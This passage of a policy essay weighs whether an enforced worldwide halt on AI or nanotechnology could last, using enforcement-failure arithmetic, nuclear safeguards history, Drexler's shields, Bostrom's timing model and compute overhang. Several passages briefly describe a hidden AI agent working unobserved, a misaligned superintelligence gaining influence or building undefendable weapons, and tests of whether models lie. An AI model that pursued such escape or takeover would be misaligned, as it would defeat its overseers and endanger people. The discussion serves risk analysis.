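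A cheap system could still miss people. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a weapon of mass destruction even if they were sure to be punished. One in a million is about 8,300 people worldwide. If the tags stopped 99.9 percent of them, about eight would succeed. That might be tolerable if each could destroy only a city, but if any of them could destroy the world, the tags would have to stop everyone.

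Bostrom was not proposing a halt. He thought that stopping all technological development would be close to impossible and would itself be a catastrophe, though he favoured holding back some especially dangerous lines of research. The tags are meant to let a dangerous technology exist while preventing its misuse. He also wrote that his paper barely discussed the downsides of surveillance, and that readers should not infer that they were minor. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* criticised the scheme as a cure-all, but its author conceded in the comments that Bostrom was giving one strong reason for it and not a final verdict.

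The tags would be better at enforcing a halt on nanotechnology than one on AI. Their cameras could record a chemist's hands or a programmer's screen. But once a programmer had started an AI agent on a hidden computer, the agent could work for weeks while the programmer and the camera were elsewhere.

Critics have attacked the hypothesis from several directions:

- *on the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that continued technological development is not a given.
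- Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, treats it as an open question whether the world is vulnerable or "friendly", meaning that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear. He also sketches "provably beneficial surveillance" as a possible answer if it is vulnerable.
- Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, wants researchers to map which technologies lead to which others, so that governments can find the black balls before anyone draws them.

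The first objection to Bostrom's example is fair, but it offers little reassurance to anyone enforcing a research halt. Most people who broke the halt would want to cure a disease, get rich or protect their country, and would think the danger exaggerated. Far more people have motives like these than want to commit mass murder.

Ćirković's map would help with the boundary that Drexler finds missing, since inspectors could concentrate on the few branches that led to disaster. It would also help anyone looking for those branches. Nielsen observes that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several ambitious people to found what became the leading AI companies.

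Ćirković also argues that totalitarian rule creates some of the people who want to destroy everything, an objection that applies especially to a conqueror. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who watches Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The mechanism is plausible, though a novel is weak evidence for it. If tags stopped 99 percent of attackers but resentment of the tags made attackers five times as common, the number who got through would fall to a twentieth of its original level instead of a hundredth.

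Drexler called such policing "a cure roughly as dangerous as the disease." That seems right for a conqueror with nobody to restrain it, but less clearly right for inspectors who only count chips. The case for limiting AI through its hardware is strongest as long as counting chips is all the inspectors have to do.

### How long the watch can last

Suppose hidden groups make ten serious attempts a year to build the dangerous technology, and inspectors stop each with 99.9 percent reliability. The chance of a fatal lapse, in which a group finishes the technology in secret, is then about 1 percent a year. Even with such excellent policing, the chance of at least one fatal lapse in a century would be about 63 percent if these rates held.

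| Yearly chance of a fatal lapse | No lapse in 20 years | No lapse in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% |
| 1% | 82% | 37% |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% |

The record of nuclear safeguards gives some idea of which row to expect. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 facilities with about 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the agency helps enforce, took effect in 1970. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, so the treaty has probably helped a good deal.

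For a technology that nobody must ever build, the record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would be a failure. Four countries have made their first nuclear weapons since the treaty took effect in 1970: India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. That is one every 14 years, or a yearly chance of about 7 percent. At that rate, the chance of going 20 years without a new one is only 23 percent. But India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and South Africa joined after it had dismantled its bombs. A conqueror would not let any country stay outside, so the closer comparison is North Korea, the only country that joined and then built a bomb. One failure in 56 years is about 1.8 percent a year, which gives a 70 percent chance of going 20 years without one.

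Even that figure may be unfair to a conqueror. Inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's accounts in 1992, long before its first test in 2006, but nobody was willing to invade. But inspectors who visited Iraq's declared sites in the 1980s missed its secret enrichment programme. Their job was also much easier than inspecting AI or nanotechnology would be, because bombs need kilograms of rare material. Even kilograms can be hard to track, though. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so a plant that handles eight tonnes a year and measures it to within 1 percent could lose ten bombs' worth within the margin of error.

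People also get careless when nothing happens. In July 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences at Y-12, the Tennessee complex where the United States stores uranium for weapons, and reached the outside of the storage building. An important camera had been broken for months, and the guards were used to false alarms. Y-12 was one of the best-protected sites in the world, and its guards knew which building to protect.

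The yearly risk would probably not stay constant. If it began at 1 percent and fell by a twentieth every year as inspectors gained experience, the chance of never having a fatal lapse would be about 82 percent, so a permanent halt could succeed even with some risk every year. But if better methods made hidden work easier and the risk grew by a tenth every year, the chance of avoiding a fatal lapse would fall to 56 percent over 20 years and to less than 1 percent over 40. Falling computing needs make a growing risk more likely for AI, unless the research ban works very well.

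The risk that a worldwide watch will fail grows the longer it lasts, which is a strong reason to prefer a halt that ends. Suppose that each year researchers have a 5 percent chance of learning how to build the technology safely, and the watch has a 1 percent chance of failing. The chance that the solution comes first is about 5/(5 + 1), or 83 percent. If the yearly chance of a solution is only 1 percent, the chance that it comes first drops to about 50 percent. If nobody is looking for a solution, or the halt has no provision for ending, a watch with a constant risk of failure will eventually fail.

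Scher and colleagues want the first kind of halt, although Article XV of their draft says that the agreement "shall be of unlimited duration". They think a pause of five years might greatly reduce the danger compared with the present race, but might not be long enough, and they want the option of decades. Their possible conditions for lifting the limits include:

- a field of alignment research that has solved problems successfully for years;
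- agreement among experts that its methods would work on superintelligence;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models;
- a single, cautious AI project under worldwide monitoring.

World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. These conditions are sensible, but each one makes the halt longer and gives the watch more time to fail. The halt must also let researchers do the work needed to meet the conditions. If they can study only old, weak models, they may never learn whether their methods would work on stronger ones, and a temporary halt would become permanent by default.

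Somebody also has to decide when the conditions have been met. Under the draft, the United States and China would both have to agree before the limits changed. After a conquest, one government would decide alone, on the advice of officials whose jobs depended on the halt continuing.

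## What happens when a halt fails in a world without defences

If inspectors eventually miss a laboratory, the outcome depends on which defences everyone else has ready. Drexler expected there to be none, because a conqueror would have stopped open work on defences along with the research it feared.

### Two kinds of active shield

The defence Drexler most wanted was a shield of tiny machines that would recognise and destroy dangerous replicators that got loose, much as white blood cells destroy bacteria. He thought this safer than relying on walls or distance, because a single replicator that got past a wall could cause disaster.

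The other kind would stop nuclear missiles, and might not need assemblers. Devices in space would fire only if they detected a mass launch, such as a thousand missiles rising at once. They would fire at either side's missiles, and no general could order them to do anything else. Drexler compared this to a sea or a mountain range, which protects the countries on both sides of it. Other governments could inspect the key designs and parts, or help to build the system.

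A replicator shield would be harder to develop, because its designers would have to test it against dangerous replicators. Drexler wanted them to do this in sealed laboratories the size of a thumb. The work space inside would be no wider than a human hair but could hold millions of assemblers. If anyone tried to break in, sensors would set off a charge hot enough to destroy everything inside. Engineers, hackers, hobbyists and automated design systems would compete to build attackers and defenders in these laboratories, and the best shields would go on to trials in Earthlike surroundings in space.

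Building these defences requires assemblers. Drexler admitted there would be a dangerous period, because a harmful replicator is far simpler to design than a system that can stop it, as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. A halt imposed in 2026, when nobody could even start building a shield, would take away the chance to work on designs in advance and, later, the chance to practise on early, weak replicators.

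### Whether the defence would win

Drexler pointed out that living things have defended themselves against molecular replicators for a billion years. Defenders also fight on home ground, with stockpiles, allies and local knowledge. He also counted on the leading force's head start in design.

The comparison with immune systems is too optimistic, as Drexler partly conceded when he wrote that failures had been common. Around 1900 a fungus from Asia reached the American chestnut, which had little resistance, and killed three to four billion trees over the next half century. Today's immune systems belong to the survivors of many such disasters. A newly designed replicator would be more like that fungus than like a germ its victims had met before, and we have only one biosphere.

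Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, rejected shields altogether. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), he wanted people to give up the most dangerous research because the technologies are "too powerful to be shielded against in the time frame of interest" (quoted in Hughes). He also worried that a shield could attack the living things it was meant to protect, as an immune system sometimes does.

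Replicators have to keep surviving after their release, which weakens the common objection that an attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose that loose machines double every day and the shield destroys 60 percent of them each day. Their number is then multiplied by 2 × 0.4, or 0.8, every day, so a thousand machines would be gone in about a month. An imperfect shield is enough if it destroys more than half of each generation, but it must already be deployed in large enough numbers and be able to recognise the machines.

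A world without a shield might still have some time. According to Hughes, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas estimated that replicators could consume the living world in about a week. Freitas also found that they would probably starve, burn themselves up or spread slowly enough for people to respond. That is reassuring only if people can design a response in time.

A shield could also help an attacker. Suppose a missile shield treats both sides equally, and the country with the world's strongest army invades a nuclear power using tanks and aircraft. The shield would not stop the invasion, but it would shoot down any large missile attack launched in retaliation. It would favour whichever side could win without missiles, so a would-be conqueror with the stronger army would want it.

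Patell and Guest set three conditions for shields that could reassure a rival:

- The rival must be confident that the weapons really are shields, that nobody can remove their limits, and that the owner is not building replacements without limits.
- Shields must make up enough of the owner's arsenal that it could not simply attack with everything else.
- Neither side can be able to trick the shields about whether an attack has happened.

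The last condition is especially difficult. A government could fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, and its rival could disguise a real attack to keep them locked. Each would also negotiate for rules that it secretly knew how to evade. Patell and Guest think a simpler limit might be easier to agree on. A long-range missile could disable itself on entering a particular country's airspace, which would require it to detect only its location, not who had started the war. After a worldwide conquest, however, no independent government would be left to check any of this.

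### How a secret breakout would happen

A secret breakout occurs when a hidden group finishes the forbidden technology before anyone stops them. A ban first stops the people who obey the law, publish their results and let colleagues criticise their safety precautions. Those who continue are willing to risk prison. They work without outside review and hurry, because every month gives the police another chance to find them. Meanwhile, nobody is building defences. When one group succeeds, its machine may escape, or the group may use it as a weapon. Everyone else then has to design a response to something they have been forbidden to study.

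This account is plausible, but it leaves out what reckless groups would do if there were no halt. They could read the careful researchers' papers and buy their equipment, so they would probably succeed sooner. The halt makes a dangerous release less likely, but more destructive if it happens. Which effect matters more depends largely on how good the defences would have been without the halt.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that without a halt somebody is certain to release a dangerous replicator within a century, and that a release with no defences has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Under the halt, nobody prepares defences, and a release happens only if the watch fails. The table uses the earlier result that a yearly risk of 1 percent adds up to about 63 percent over a century, and a yearly risk of 0.1 percent to about 10 percent.

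| Chance that a release is catastrophic after a century of open defensive work | Catastrophe without a halt | Halt with a 1% yearly risk of failure | Halt with a 0.1% yearly risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (defences work well) | 20% | 51% | 8% |
| 60% (defences help a little) | 60% | 51% | 8% |
| 80% (no defence is possible) | 80% | 51% | 8% |

Drexler's premise holds only if defences would have worked well and policing of the halt is fairly unreliable. He had good reason to assume both, since he was optimistic about shields and pessimistic about permanent policing. Someone with the opposite views could accept his account of the breakout and still think the halt worthwhile.

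### Whether a ban can spare defensive research

The simplest reply to premise 6 is that a conqueror does not have to stop defensive work. The Biological Weapons Convention already allows countries to keep germs for protective and other peaceful purposes. Hughes argues that a complete ban on work with smallpox, anthrax and Ebola would have held back vaccines, antibiotics and ways to detect outbreaks. He considers this one reason Joy's proposal could not work, but it also supports a narrower ban.

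A ban on dangerous research that spares defensive research is difficult to write. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that, while trying to make a virus to sterilise pest mice, they had added a gene to mousepox, a relative of smallpox. The altered virus killed even mice with natural resistance, along with many that had been vaccinated. Two years later, a team at Saint Louis University announced that it had made a deadlier version to test treatments. The first group was working on pest control and the second on defence, so a ban on weapons research would have stopped neither.

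Some defences don't require anyone to make the threat first. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) criticises a scenario in which an AI kills nearly everyone with a disease that spreads quietly. It argues that if enough places sequenced the viruses around them in real time, such a disease could hardly reach the whole population undetected. Detectors and air filters are easy to exempt from a halt because they work against many germs and don't teach anyone how to make one, while vaccines and drugs for a particular threat are harder to exempt.

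AI research has a similar problem. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of whom worked mainly on safety, published a way to train AI with human judgements. People compared two examples of an AI's behaviour, and the AI learned to produce more of what they preferred. The method was meant partly to help AI do what people want, and it did. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small language model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The method then helped make ChatGPT popular, which greatly intensified the AI race. An inspector in 2017 would have had good reasons both to allow the research and to forbid it.

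A halt could more easily exempt tests of whether an existing AI model lies or can be tricked, because these tests need not produce a better model. But a conqueror would probably keep the most sensitive defensive work in its own secret laboratories, away from the hackers and hobbyists whom Drexler wanted to look for flaws. Defences developed there would be better than none, though they might fail against an attack their designers had not thought of.

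### When no defence would have worked

Scher and colleagues reject the idea that people could respond to superintelligence by building defences and adapting. They expect AI to help create at least one weapon that is cheap to use and too difficult to defend against. Attackers might also have a temporary advantage even where defenders would eventually win. For example, software engineers may one day secure every power grid against hackers, but AI may be able to attack the grids before the engineers finish.

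If that is right, a halt on AI does not deprive the world of a useful defence, because a misaligned superintelligence could invent attacks that nobody had prepared for. The only reliable defence might be another superintelligence that people could trust, and if they knew how to build one, they would have less need for a halt. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a related objection to its own advice, that work on alignment is the only preparation worth doing because an aligned superintelligence could deal with the other problems.

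Drexler now argues in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that people can direct capabilities at the level of superintelligence through structured workflows, without creating an independent agent with its own plans. Defenders could then use a great deal of machine intelligence without having to trust it with command. If he is right, premise 6 applies to AI as well, because a halt would deprive the defenders of their best tool. But the hidden group might be less careful and build an independent agent.

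The first dangerous AI may also be easier to defend against than the word "superintelligence" suggests. A hidden group with a few hundred chips could run far fewer copies of its AI than a company could, and the AI might need months to gain money and influence. Good computer security and disease monitoring could help substantially during that time, so a conqueror would be foolish to neglect them just because they would not stop a much stronger system.

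### What people lose while they wait

A halt that prevents a catastrophe may still lead to many deaths. Umbrello and Baum expected molecular manufacturing to make solar panels much cheaper and to help remove carbon dioxide from the air. Countries might also give up nuclear weapons if they had cheap, precise conventional ones. Umbrello and Baum also saw serious dangers from terrorists and faster AI development, but leaned towards thinking the technology would do more good than harm. Under a permanent ban, the world would lose these protections against climate change and nuclear war.

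The best-known recent argument against long delays to AI is in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could keep everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise remaining life expectancy from about 40 years to about 1,400. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, the launch raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means x must be below about 97 percent. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

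Bostrom does not conclude that anyone should accept a 97 percent risk. His later models let safety improve over time, and most recommend some delay when the risk starts high. A simplified version shows why. Suppose 2.5 percent of people die each year, and launching now has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, but each year of research cuts that risk by a tenth.

| Years of waiting | Risk at launch | Chance that someone alive now benefits |
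|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 19% | 64% |
| 20 | 6% | 57% |
| 30 | 2% | 46% |

The best delay in this example is about nine years. If the delay lasts more than about 27 years, a person alive today would have done better with an immediate launch, even at a 50 percent risk. If safety research makes no progress during the halt, every year of waiting worsens that person's chances.

The result depends heavily on counting only people alive now. Bostrom does this deliberately and leaves future generations for other work. Somebody who counts them could justify waiting centuries to remove a small risk of extinction. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* also objected that the calculation assumes away "almost all moral and practical problems". In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating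 AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. His criticism seems fairest where the paper recommends speeding up, because its huge gains in lifespan assume that superintelligence would both be safe and succeed in medicine.

Bostrom also thinks the timing of a pause matters more than its length. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have a system capable of AGI to study, so he often favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier, before inspectors have to police the use of models as well as their training. A conqueror who acted after AGI would have better material to study than one who acted before it, but less time, because a thief or a careless employee could end the halt in a day.

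### Resuming with more computers

Researchers call it an overhang when developers could quickly make their systems more capable if allowed to. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* treats it as uncertain whether a company that stopped large training runs would later resume at its old pace or catch up to where it would have been without the halt. If it caught up, the halt would have delayed progress less, and everybody else would have to cope with several years of progress at once.

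The size of the overhang depends on what the halt allows. Suppose it caps training runs for ten years, but the price of computing still halves every two years and better methods still cut the computing needed to a third each year. A company with the same budget could then train a model with about 1.9 million times the effective computing. Without the halt, training runs growing fourfold a year, combined with the same better methods, would have increased effective computing twelvefold every year. The jump therefore equals nearly six years of ordinary progress, so the halt would still have delayed progress by about four years.

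This supports *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, which says that people should not presume the rebound will outweigh the delay that caused it. A commenter on the essay estimated that after a three-year pause, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing, which requires a fourfold improvement every year. But the two graphics cards in the commenter's example came out about two years apart, so the same trend would give only an eightfold improvement over three years. Even so, six years of progress in one training run would be dangerous, because nobody could have learned from the models in between.

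Some people have argued for building AI quickly to avoid a hardware overhang. The article *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, replies that releasing stronger models as early as possible does not teach anyone how to align them. It adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the argument in 2023 and then rushed to build far more computing hardware.

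A conqueror could avoid most of the overhang by controlling chips and research as well as training. The naval treaties between the world wars were less complete. From 1922 the main naval powers largely stopped building battleships, but they kept their shipyards and designers. A commenter on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* notes that Italy misreported the weight of its ships and Japan eventually left the treaty. Warship building then grew very fast, though this is weak evidence of an overhang because the Second World War would have caused a boom anyway.

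Resentment in conquered countries would add to the danger. People there would have lost a war and would then see foreign inspectors stop research that might cure their parents. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so a long halt would be hardest to defend to them. Some people in conquered countries would hide scientists or equipment, and an engineer who would never have joined a reckless project before the war might now think it patriotic. If the halt then collapsed, these countries would have a strong reason to race, so that nobody could conquer them again.

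### Which failures are worse than no halt

A forced halt that fails within a few years is almost certainly worse than no halt. People would have suffered the war and any nuclear retaliation it caused, and gained very little time.

Delaying a breakout makes it worse if the halt also prevents defences that would have worked. Drexler's loose replicators are the clearest example, provided he was right about shields. A century of open research might have produced a shield that could contain an accident, but after a century of suppression people would face the first replicator without one. This argument is weaker if the conqueror exempts defensive work from the ban and lets outsiders test it, and weaker still if Joy was right that shields would arrive too late.

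If a hidden group builds a misaligned superintelligence thirty years into a halt, and nothing could have stopped such a system, the outcome is no worse than if a company had built it at the start. Everyone except those killed in the war would have had thirty more years. The outcome would be worse only if open research would have solved alignment in that time. A halt that forbids alignment research therefore risks extending to AI Drexler's objection to halting nanotechnology, which is that the world would have no defences if the halt failed.

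An open collapse is harder to judge. Governments that suspect a hidden project may abandon the halt and build superintelligence themselves, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. If safety researchers have used the time well, the delay will probably have helped despite the overhang. If they have not, the race will resume with more computers and more enemies, and the safety problem will still be unsolved.

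Finally, a halt can fail by lasting too long. Bostrom warns that a brief pause could become a permanent ban even if nobody chose one. People would still be better off under the ban if the technology would probably have killed everyone. But if the danger was small, or if researchers had already learned to control it, the conqueror would be preventing cures for no good reason, and the people who wanted them would have no other government to turn to.
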